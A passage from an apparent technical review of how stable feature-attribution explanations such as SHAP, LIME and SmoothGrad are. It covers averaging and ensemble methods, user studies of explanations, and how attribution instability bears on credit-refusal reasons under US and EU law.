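The same causes of instability affect large generative models. Their prompts contain redundant words, their tokenizers split words, and an engineer still has to choose a baseline and an output. The measurements are harder to generalize. A correlation of 0.15 for a news classifier is weak evidence about a chatbot with hundreds of times as many parameters, and the tasks tested so far already differ greatly from one another.

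The frozen-layer result suggests that light fine-tuning, which changes few of a model's weights, might keep explanations more stable. None of these studies tested this on a large generative model. A test would need several fine-tuning runs with different seeds, as would any comparison of attributions before and after fine-tuning. Repeating a large model's initial training with many seeds would take far more compute.

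Tests of rephrasing and decoding settings require fewer resources, but the existing ones omit the most useful comparison, which is whether paraphrasing the prompt changes the top tokens more than rerunning the explainer does. A researcher could test this by fixing an answer, running the explainer twice on the original prompt, and then running it on a paraphrase. Outsiders can do this only with some models. Shilpika and colleagues note that the token probabilities their method needs are easy to obtain when a model runs locally, but not through a chatbot or a company's interface.

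## Smoothing and averaging attributions

An average of several attributions is usually more stable than any one of them, but it may describe something other than the original model.

| What goes into the average | What becomes more stable | What the average describes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients at noisy copies of one input | Scores for nearly identical inputs | A smoothed version of the model |
| Repeated runs of the explainer | Scores from reruns on one model | The same model |
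| Scores from retrained models | Scores after retraining | An average of the models |

### Noisy copies of the input

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input $n$ times and averages the gradients:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x+\epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The gradient of $f(x) = |x|$ is 1 at $x = 0.01$ and −1 at $x = -0.01$. Averaging the gradient over copies of the input with added noise of standard deviation 0.1 reduces the difference between the two points from 2 to about 0.16. At $x = 0.01$, about 54% of the noisy copies are positive and have a gradient of 1, while the other 46% have a gradient of −1, so the average is about 0.08. At $x = -0.01$, the average is about −0.08.

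For a model without jumps, such as a ReLU network, the average gradient is also the gradient of the average output:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}[f(x+\epsilon)]$$

SmoothGrad therefore explains a smoothed version of the model exactly, apart from sampling error. The smoothed version can behave differently from the original. For example, at $x = 0.01$ the smoothed version of $|x|$ outputs about 0.08, while $|x|$ outputs 0.01.

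The equality holds only for signed gradients. If software takes absolute values before averaging, every copy in this example contributes 1, and the average no longer describes the smoothed model.

SmoothGrad also adds randomness to a method that had none. With 50 copies, the average in this example has a standard deviation of 0.14, so about a quarter of runs would give it the wrong sign. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50 copies, but they judged the maps by eye. They also found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range usually looked best, though the ideal amount varied between images.

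Noise can push pixels outside the valid range, for example by making a black pixel darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) measures this "inherent noise" by the probability of leaving the range and finds values as high as 12.6%. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends keeping the noisy copies within the range and notes that smoothing makes the attribution slightly less precise about the original input.

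Other methods smooth the model itself. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups SmoothGrad with NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights, and FusionGrad, which combines the two. Smilkov and colleagues also found that adding noise to the images during training made the maps clearer, and that using SmoothGrad on the resulting network made them clearer still. But training with noise produces a different network, so these maps don't explain the original one.

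A bank could instead make its decisions with the smoothed model, by averaging the model's outputs over many noisy copies of each application. SmoothGrad would then explain the model the bank actually uses, but each decision would require running the original model many times, and some decisions would change.

### Repeated runs of the explainer

Averaging more runs of Kernel SHAP on one model leaves the target unchanged, but halving the error takes four times as many samples. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, reduce the error without adding samples. They approximate the model near the input with a simple function whose SHAP values they can calculate exactly. They then estimate SHAP values for both the model and the approximation, using the same random feature sets:

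$$\tilde\phi = \hat\phi - c\,(\hat\psi - \psi)$$

Suppose the estimate $\hat\phi$ for the model is 0.32, the estimate $\hat\psi$ for the approximation is 0.25 and the approximation's exact value $\psi$ is 0.20. The random sets made the approximation's score 0.05 too high, so they probably inflated the model's score too. With $c = 1$, the corrected score is 0.27.

If the two estimates have a correlation of $r$, the best choice of $c$ multiplies the variance by $1 - r^2$. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, about the same reduction as taking five times as many samples.

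Goldwasser and Hooker took 40 inputs from each of five datasets and explained each input 50 times. The table gives their results for the German credit data, with ranges across four versions of the method.

| Model | Fall in variance, top five features | Fall in rank changes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83–94% | 59–67% |
| Neural network | 55–87% | 36–61% |
| Random forest | 14–24% | 6–17% |

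The correction works less well for random forests because their outputs change in steps, which a smooth function approximates poorly. Its effect also depends on the data. For a neural network on census data, the change in variance ranged from a 61% fall to a 1% rise. Rankings improve less than variances because the typical error is the square root of the variance. Removing 84% of the variance removes only 60% of the typical error.

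The correction should not shift the scores on average. Goldwasser and Hooker checked this by comparing the sum of the scores with the total that SHAP values must add up to, and found no sign of bias.

### Intervals around the scores

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) adds a measure of uncertainty to each score. Its methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, treat the explainer's linear regression as a Bayesian model and report a range that contains each coefficient with, for example, 95% probability. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, the ranges overlapped after 100 variations, so the leading feature was unclear. After 2,000 variations, one feature clearly led.

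They also estimate how many more variations a user needs after a first batch of $S$:

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/z)^2} - S$$

Here $s^2$ is the weighted squared error of the linear fit, $\bar\pi$ is the average weight of a variation, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% probability. Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the range, but in the formula it is the distance from the estimate to either end. If $s^2 = 0.02$, $\bar\pi = 0.5$ and $W = 0.05$, a user who has drawn 100 variations needs about 146 more.

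Slack and colleagues report that their explanations were on average 53% more stable than those of LIME and SHAP. The ranges can't be the source of this gain, because the scores are identical to those of LIME or SHAP when the variations and weights are the same. The gain must come from drawing more or better variations, or from other differences in settings. For example, one of their additions chooses variations where the linear model's predictions are least certain, which made the process up to twice as fast.

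A narrow range means that another run would probably give a similar result, even if the linear model fits badly. As the number of variations grows, the ranges shrink to zero, while a separate error term approaches the linear model's misfit. A bank should therefore check both the range and the error term.

### Averaging over models

SHAP scores are linear in the model. If several models share the same background data, the average of their signed scores is exactly the SHAP score of a model that averages their outputs:

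$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_i(f_m) = \phi_i\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m\right)$$

This fails for absolute scores. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal for every applicant, so the two models below make almost the same predictions. The input is $(1,1)$ and the baseline is $(0,0)$.

| | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Model $1.5a - 0.5b$ | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Model $0.5a + 0.5b$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
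| Average of signed scores | 1 | 0 |
| Average of absolute scores | 1 | 0.5 |

The average of the two models is $a$, which does not depend on $b$. The signed average correctly gives $b$ a score of zero, while the absolute average gives it 0.5. The 0.5 measures how much the individual models depend on $b$, but it does not explain the averaged model.

The equality also requires the combined model to average the same output that SHAP explains. It fails if SHAP explains each model's raw score but the bank averages probabilities or counts votes.

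### Selective ensembles

In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) train several networks that differ only in their random seed or in one training row. The ensemble returns the networks' most common prediction if its lead over the runner-up is statistically significant, and otherwise abstains. At the 5% significance level, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of returning a prediction other than the one the training procedure produces most often.

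With five models, even a unanimous vote has a 6.25% chance of arising from coin flips, so the ensemble always abstains. With ten models and two classes, at least nine must agree.

On the German credit data, 57% of test applicants got different predictions from at least two of 24 single models trained with different seeds. Selective ensembles never gave conflicting predictions with ten models each, but they abstained for 29% of applicants, compared with 16.5% for ensembles of 20. On the other six datasets, ensembles of ten abstained in 3% to 6% of cases.

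The guarantee covers only predictions. Black and colleagues prove that two classifiers can predict the same label for every input and still have completely different gradients almost everywhere. In practice, when single models were trained on German credit data with different seeds, their explanations for the same applicant shared only 27% of the top five features. The same model's explanations for two different applicants shared 20%.

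Averaging the models' gradients roughly doubled agreement on key measures across the datasets. When the single models disagreed a lot, letting the ensemble abstain raised agreement further, partly because this removed the hardest cases. The averaged gradients don't exactly explain the ensemble's decision, because that decision is a vote.

### DASH

Caraker and colleagues propose a method called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) for stabilizing importance rankings. Caraker and colleagues describe the full procedure:

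1. Train 200 XGBoost models with random settings, letting each tree use only 10% to 50% of the features.
2. Keep the models that predict nearly as well as the best one.
3. From these, choose up to 30 that rely on different features.
4. Average their signed SHAP scores for each row, then rank the features by average absolute size.

DASH was compared with the best of 30 tuned models and with a plain average over 30 models that differed only in their seed. The table gives the mean Spearman correlation between the rankings from 50 repetitions.

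| Data | Best single model | Seed average | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California house prices | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Most of the gain comes from averaging rather than from step 3. On the breast cancer data, choosing models at random from those that passed step 2 gave 0.919. On the superconductor data, choosing the most accurate models gave 0.976, which is better than DASH.

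All the repetitions on real data used the same split, so these figures don't show how the rankings would change with new data. A simulation paired each of seven datasets with each of seven training seeds. Compared with the best single model, DASH cut the variation due to the seed by 86% but the variation due to the dataset by only 31%. Averaging models trained on one sample of patients therefore cannot replace a second sample.

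DASH also costs about three times as much computation as tuning a single model.

### How many models to average

In a later paper, Caraker and colleagues use the name DASH for any average of absolute SHAP scores over independently trained models. Their results are less favourable than their claim that 25 or more models bring the flip rate below 1%. On simulated data, 25 models lowered the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. On the breast cancer data, the order of the features "worst perimeter" and "worst area" still flipped 29.8% of the time.

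The number of models needed depends on the gap between the two features. Let $\Delta$ be the average gap and $\sigma$ its standard deviation between models. Averaging $M$ models divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt M$, so if the average gap is roughly normal, it has the wrong sign with probability $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma)$. Keeping this below 5% requires

$$M \ge 1.645^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

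A gap of half a standard deviation needs $2.71 \times 4 = 10.8$, or 11 models. For a 1% limit, the 2.71 becomes 5.41.

| Gap in standard deviations | Models for 5% | Models for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 22 |
| 0.25 | 44 | 87 |
| 0.15 | 121 | 241 |

These are the chances that one ensemble gets the order wrong. If that chance is 5%, two independent ensembles would disagree 9.5% of the time. With 25 models, the chance of a wrong order falls below 1% only for gaps of at least 0.47 standard deviations. The gap between worst perimeter and worst area is about 0.15. If two features are exactly tied, adding models will not make their order stable.

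Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating the gap from five pilot models, which is too few for a reliable estimate. If the true gap is 0.5 standard deviations, the estimate has a standard error of 0.45, so it could easily come out at 1. The bank would then train three models instead of 11. It can use the Z-test from the same paper to check whether the final average separates the features.

If training occasionally produces a badly broken model, the median score is a safer summary than the mean, though with normally distributed scores it needs about 57% more models for the same precision. But if $a$ scores 1 in half the models and 0 in the other half, the median of 25 models will be either 0 or 1, depending on which models were sampled, while the mean will be near ½.

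A different remedy is to leave two features unranked when their confidence intervals overlap. In the simulations, this rule gave flip rates of 0.2% to 3.1%, but it ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs.

### Certified stability

Some smoothing methods come with a mathematical guarantee. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) consider whether a model that is given only the features an explanation selects would make the same prediction if it were given more of the input. They prove that limited forms of this stability hold if hiding or revealing a feature can change the model's output only slightly.

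Ordinary models rarely meet that condition, so the method builds a smoothed model that does. It hides random features many times and averages the outputs. Suppose each run keeps each available feature with probability $\lambda$, and the outputs lie between 0 and 1. Revealing one more feature affects only the runs that keep it, so the average changes by at most $\lambda$, and revealing $k$ features changes it by at most $k\lambda$. If the leading class is ahead by a margin $g$, the prediction cannot change as long as $2k\lambda < g$. With $\lambda = 1/8$ and a margin of 0.6, revealing any two extra features cannot change the prediction.

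A smaller $\lambda$ can cover more features but hides more of the input. With $\lambda = 1/8$, each run on a table with 16 columns would use only two on average, which would probably reduce accuracy. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model. Xue and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for LIME and SHAP explanations of image and language models, but these don't ensure that the scores stay the same when someone reruns the explainer or retrains the model.

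A probabilistic guarantee, like the earlier one for random variations of an image, requires no smoothing and doesn't reduce accuracy. If the prediction stays the same after each of 150 random additions of features, a bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of such additions would change it.

### When the average describes no model in use

Suppose half of a bank's retrained models are $f = a$ and half are $f = b$, and the bank uses $f = a$. Averaging the models' attributions gives each feature a score of ½. This is misleading for an applicant whom the bank refuses, because $b$ played no part in the decision and improving it would not help. The average would be the same if every model were $(a+b)/2$, so it also does not show that the models disagree.

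Caraker and colleagues reply that the average describes what models of this kind tend to learn from the data, rather than the deployed model. They recommend using DASH to check the deployed model and recording both rankings. The bank would then tell the applicant that $a$ was the reason, and its records would show that the reason depended on chance during training.

The records should also include how much the models disagree. Caraker and colleagues measure this with an index that divides the standard deviation of a feature's scores between models by its average importance. They label important features "robust drivers" if their index is below the median, but half the features will always fall below the median, even if all of them are unstable. On the breast cancer data, the "robust drivers" had an index of about 0.9 to 1.0, so their scores varied between models by nearly as much as their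 average size.

The reply also doesn't specify which models to average. A seed average describes one training procedure, while DASH describes a deliberately varied set of procedures. To spread credit among correlated features, DASH limits the features available to each tree, which forces models to use substitutes. In one simulation, two features had a correlation of 0.9, but only one affected the outcome. The irrelevant feature received 6.8% of the credit from the best single model, 7.4% from a seed average and 8.9% from DASH. At a correlation of 0.95, DASH gave it 17.3%.

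The objection no longer applies if the bank makes its decisions with the averaged model. The average of the signed SHAP scores is then an exact explanation of the model in use, provided each model's scores are exact and use the same background data. However, the bank would have to run every model for each application. Retraining the whole ensemble could also still change the order of two nearly tied reasons.

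## Studies of people who use attributions

Someone who reads an attribution usually sees the result of one run on one model, with no indication that another run or a retrained model might have produced a different attribution. The practical importance of instability therefore depends on whether readers compare explanations and what they do when two conflict.

### Who reads attributions

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organizations. Among organizations that already explained their models, feature attributions were the most common method, and most of those were Shapley values. Engineers were the main readers and used the attributions to check models before release. Some loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators also saw them, but the people affected by the decisions generally did not.

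Many organizations judged an explanation by whether experts found it reasonable. One company that explains credit models had risk analysts check that a model used the same features a person would. The company found that LIME's explanations often conflicted with human intuition. Bhatt and colleagues point to LIME's random sampling, a known source of fragility in its explanations.

An unstable explainer can pass this kind of check by luck. Suppose the analysts would accept the reasons from 30% of LIME runs, and an engineer reruns LIME whenever the reasons look odd. The chance of getting acceptable reasons within five runs is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%. No interviewee mentioned anyone doing this, but a company could guard against it by keeping a record of every run.

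### When explainers disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most said that explanations disagreed if the top features, their order or their signs differed. All but one said that scores from different methods were not directly comparable. For users like these, rank-based measures of stability are more relevant than Euclidean distance.

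The researchers then compared six explainers using several measures, including top-k overlap and a stricter one called rank agreement, which counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Suppose one explainer lists savings, duration and history, and another lists amount, savings and duration. Their top-3 overlap is two out of three, but their rank agreement is zero because both shared features are one place lower in the second list.

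On a news classifier, rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of explainers. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features, but some of those features may be in both explainers' lists at different positions. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

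Sampling noise probably explains little of this disagreement, because the researchers used enough samples for the scores to settle. Some of it arises because the explainers measure different things. On tabular data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad but not with integrated gradients or gradient times input. For the model $2a + b$ with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the gradient gives scores of 2 and 1, while gradient times input gives 2 and 3. Both are correct, but only gradient times input accounts for how far each feature is from zero.

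In a separate survey, 25 researchers and engineers compared pairs of explanations for predictions on COMPAS and judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. The 68% figure isn't an estimate of how often explainers disagree in practice, because the survey used pairs selected to have varying levels of agreement.

When participants saw a disagreement between explanations, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave were about the method's general merits, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In another third, they said one explanation matched their intuition better. One participant called gradient explanations "more unstable", which is true when the input changes slightly but not when the method is rerun.

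The paper also reports that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule for resolving disagreements or no method. That figure comes from only 14 people who had encountered this problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no clear answer and two used measures such as faithfulness.

*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) suggests that educators also choose explanations that confirm their beliefs about a course. In the study, 21 educators each saw three explanations of student success for each of two courses: one from SHAP, one from LIME and a confounder. Only three educators trusted the same method most for both courses, compared with about seven expected by chance. LIME was the favourite of 82% of educators for one course and of none for another.

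### Data scientists who trusted the tools too much

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (*Interpreting Interpretability*, 2020) tested whether data scientists could use explanations to find faults in data and models. They planted common problems in census data on income. For example, they changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average age, which made predictions of high income spike at 38.

Eleven data scientists explored the data using either SHAP or a generalized additive model (GAM), whose output is the sum of one curve per feature. On average, they noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only three noticed that two columns recorded the same information about education. Such redundancy can make rankings change when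 a model is retrained.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident in the model than those who saw the real charts. But the two groups were about equally confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they gave the model similar ratings for readiness to deploy. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds gave the model a high rating for deployment.

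Rearranging the feature names changed the ranking far more than a typical rerun would, so a loan officer who sees one SHAP chart is unlikely to notice if a rerun swaps savings and duration. Participants saw only one version of the charts, though, and might have been more suspicious if they had seen both.

Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the scores in an explanation of a single prediction, and more than half did not understand them at all. Participants who read the charts more accurately, or who had more experience with machine learning, gave the model lower ratings for deployment.

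*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found a similar pattern with explanations of biased models. People who understood the charts better saw more bias (0.27 points more per point of comprehension), and people who saw more bias trusted the model less (2.35 points less per point of perceived bias). The indirect effect of comprehension on trust, through perceived bias, was therefore −0.63, compared with a direct effect of 0.05. These statistical estimates don't prove that teaching people to read the charts would lower their trust.

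### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were.

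Every participant first assessed two patients without AI, then six with AI predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

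| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations may have helped somewhat or not at all, but they probably did not offset the whole loss of 11.3 points. With the standard model, the extra gain of 1.5 points was also well within the margin of error.

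Many participants may not have known what to look for. Nearly 67% did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians need to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

This experiment varied the model's quality, not the stability of its explanations. Even a repeatable, faithful heatmap can fail to alert a doctor to a biased prediction, so stability alone would not make heatmaps a safeguard. Deliberate tampering may be even harder to notice, since the two physicians who looked for altered X-rays in an earlier study did no better than guessing.

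### Fraud analysts and eight versions of SHAP

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared stability with people's reactions more directly. In the study, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from four public datasets and a set of real financial transactions. Each case came with either no explanation or an explanation from one of eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in absent features.

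The table shows five of the versions. Sensitivity is how much a version's scores change when the input changes slightly, relative to the change in the model's output. It is given as an average rank, and a lower rank means more stable scores. For clarity, an odds ratio above 1 means that participants were more likely to call the explanation clear than the average explanation. For confidence, it means that they were more likely to report higher confidence in their decision than with no explanation.

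| How SHAP fills in absent features | Sensitivity rank | Clarity (odds ratio) | Confidence (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random values | 2.81 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Each feature drawn separately from the data | 3.51 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values that fit the known features | 4.73 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Changed inputs that alter the prediction | 5.21 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Rows with chosen model outputs | 6.77 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

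Participants found both the most stable and the least stable versions confusing. The two versions that raised confidence the most had intermediate stability. A bank therefore can't use a stability score to predict whether its staff will find an explanation clear.

No version reliably improved accuracy, although several raised confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead analysts to rely too much on the model. But the accuracy estimates are imprecise. The version with the highest clarity score had an odds ratio for accuracy of 1.19, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7, so it could have improved accuracy moderately or reduced it slightly.

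All the explanations came from networks trained to predict SHAP scores in a single step, which avoids sampling noise. The study therefore did not test how analysts react when rerunning an explanation changes the reasons.

### Showing people uncertainty and disagreement

A natural remedy is to tell readers how uncertain an explanation is, for example by marking two features as tied. Few recent experiments have tested this with attributions, so most of the evidence comes from similar displays.

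In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice about vehicle prices. Some also saw two separate assessments, one based on the vehicle's photograph and one on its specifications. Participants followed the advice more often when the assessments agreed, but seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions, even though it could have helped them spot the AI's errors. This may be because the interface didn't explain what a disagreement meant. The paper also cites an earlier study in which adding each model's attributions to a simple disagreement signal could increase overreliance.

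If people respond the same way to repeated SHAP runs, showing them two runs could raise their trust when the runs agree without lowering it when the runs differ. That would be a problem because runs that agree can still be wrong.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants assessed claims with the help of an AI system. Explaining the system's uncertainty in words had little effect on their decisions. Participants who read the explanations found them helpful and said they used them, but they relied on wrong advice about as much as those who saw no explanation.

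Readers can also misunderstand what the uncertainty refers to. *FINCH* (2025) tested a tool that charts how combinations of features affect a prediction and shows the uncertainty of those effects. The participants were experienced in machine learning, but one thought the display showed how uncertain the model was about its prediction. The same confusion could arise with SHAP, where a confident prediction like Alice's can have unstable attributions.

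*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. People relied on the AI more when explanations gave a range of values than when they received no explanation. Explanations that gave a single value had no significant effect on reliance. The increase from ranges disappeared when the researchers hid key features from participants.

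Visible contradictions in an explanation may help people reject wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants were most likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answer when its explanation was consistent, and less likely when the explanation contradicted itself. This was an additional analysis with only 155 responses in the inconsistent group, and the study could not test whether contradictions also made people less likely to accept correct answers.

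Another option is to let people test an explanation. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), eight participants first saw only attributions, and two trusted them strongly because they looked plausible. Participants then used a tool that strengthens or weakens parts of the network and shows how the prediction changes. Afterwards, six of the eight based their trust on what they had observed. Everyone used the tools in the same order, so some of the change may have come from practice.

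### Participants with little at stake

Most of these experiments measured how people responded to one display in an artificial task. The data scientists who rated a model as ready for deployment received a $20 gift card and were not accountable for its mistakes. The clinicians diagnosed written cases, and Krishna and colleagues told their participants to assume the prediction was correct. People with more at stake might examine an explanation more carefully, but they might also have less time for it. Low stakes probably do not fully explain the weak results, since the fraud study included professionals and still found no reliable gain in accuracy.

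A more direct test of instability would randomly assign loan officers to see one SHAP run, two runs, or one list with the unstable ranks marked as ties. Some of the model's predictions would be wrong, and the researchers would measure how often officers corrected those and how often they overrode correct ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 73% to 78%, the test would need about 1,160 independent decisions in each group, and more if each officer made several.

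Explanations for loan applicants need a separate test, because the law may require lenders to give applicants the reasons for a refusal. Researchers could follow refused applicants who act on those reasons and record how many are approved when they apply again.

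## What attribution-based audits can and cannot establish

An attribution-based audit uses feature attributions as evidence of what a model relies on. A bank might use one to check its refusal letters, or a regulator to look for discrimination. Whether unstable attributions invalidate the audit depends on what the auditor wants to know.

### Three audit questions

| Question | Example of a finding | What undermines it |
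|---|---|---|
| What does the deployed model depend on? | This model refused the applicant mainly because of low income | The reasons change when the auditor reruns the explainer |
| What does the training procedure tend to produce? | Models trained this way rely mainly on income | The reasons change when the bank retrains the model |
| What is true of the world? | Low income makes people default | The reasons change with new data, or all the models share a bias |

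Retraining a model cannot disprove a finding about the deployed version. If TreeSHAP gives the exact scores for a given model, applicant and set of background rows, those scores remain correct for that model even if every retrained model would have different ones.

Disagreement between reruns on the same model is more damaging than sensitivity to small input changes, because at least one of the lists of reasons must be a poor estimate. Such sensitivity only limits how far a finding extends. A reason can be right for one applicant but wrong for an otherwise identical applicant with slightly more savings.

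A finding about the training procedure requires many trained models. Caraker and colleagues prove that any method for certifying whether the order of two features is stable needs at least $\sigma^2/(8\Delta^2)$ models, even if it may be wrong a third of the time. Here $\Delta$ is the smallest average gap in importance the method must detect, and $\sigma$ is the gap's standard deviation across models. For a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation, the minimum is 13 models, and their Z-test needs about 570. An outside auditor who can query the deployed model but cannot retrain it therefore can't make such a finding with any explainer.

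Conclusions about the world need more evidence than agreement among retrained models. These models can agree because they share the same unrepresentative data, and a feature can predict defaults without causing them.

### One applicant, two models

Suppose a bank scores applicants on monthly income, debt ratio (the share of income that goes to debt payments) and length of credit history. The average applicant earns $5,000 a month, has a debt ratio of 30% and a credit history of 48 months, and scores 100 points. The pass mark is 70. In the bank's data, each extra $1,000 of income usually comes with a debt ratio 10 percentage points lower, so two models can weight these two features differently and still make nearly the same predictions.

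| Model | Each extra $1,000 of income | Each extra point of debt ratio | Each extra month of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | +30 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Retrained | +10 | −3 | +0.5 |

An applicant earns $4,000, pays $1,600 of it (40%) towards debts and has 36 months of history. Both models give a score of 54, which is 46 points below average. With all applicants as background data, SHAP divides the 46 points as follows.

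| Model | Income | Debt ratio | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | −30 | −10 | −6 |
| Retrained | −10 | −30 | −6 |

Each row is correct for its own model. The deployed model made the decision, so the refusal letter should give income as the main reason.

The difference matters if the applicant acts on the letter. Cutting debt payments to $1,200 would lower the debt ratio to 30%. The retrained model would then score the application 84 and approve it, but the deployed model would score it 64 and refuse it again.

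As Caraker and colleagues suggest, the letter could instead name income and debt ratio as joint main reasons. That would be accurate here because both lowered the deployed model's score, but false if that model ignored the debt ratio.

Listing two reasons for a refusal instead of one doesn't stop the explanation from depending on the model either. In simulated loan applications, the top two reasons depended on the model for 71.8% of refused applicants.

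### Refusal reasons in US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. Under the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

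These duties concern the decision the lender made, and therefore the deployed model. A lender does not breach them merely because a retrained model would have produced different reasons, but it might if a noisy SHAP run omits a principal reason or names a factor the model did not use.

The comment also allows lenders to choose the reasons in more than one way. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. For a model that simply adds up points, the differences from these averages are SHAP scores computed with two different sets of background data.

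Suppose applicants just above the pass mark earn $4,300 on average, with a debt ratio of 37% and 44 months of history. The deployed model then gives these scores:

| Comparison group | Income | Debt ratio | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −30 | −10 | −6 |
| Applicants just above the pass mark | −9 | −3 | −4 |

Credit history replaces debt ratio as the second reason, and each list follows a method the CFPB accepts. A lender may also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either method. SHAP could qualify, but a lender would struggle to defend two runs that share no top reasons, like Alice's.

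In a note to its 2022 circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The regulation and its official interpretation still require accurate reasons, so lenders have good reason to check their explainers.

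### Explanations in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives applicants a right to an explanation, which the EU's Court of Justice clarified on February 27, 2025, in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. As SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts, the court ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

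The court also suggested telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A SHAP score does not show this, but the bank can find out by rerunning its model with different inputs. In the credit example, if debt payments stay at $1,600, raising monthly income to $4,410 also lowers the debt ratio to 36.3%, so the calculation has to change both features. The higher income and lower ratio together add 16 points, just enough for the deployed model to approve the loan.

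The revised Consumer Credit Directive adds rights to human intervention, a comprehensible explanation and a review of the decision. It has applied since November 20, 2026.

The EU's AI Act contains two further duties:

- **Article 13** requires the company that provides a high-risk system to give users of the system, such as banks, instructions that cover its known limitations and, where applicable, how to interpret and explain its output.
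- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation from the organization that used the system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

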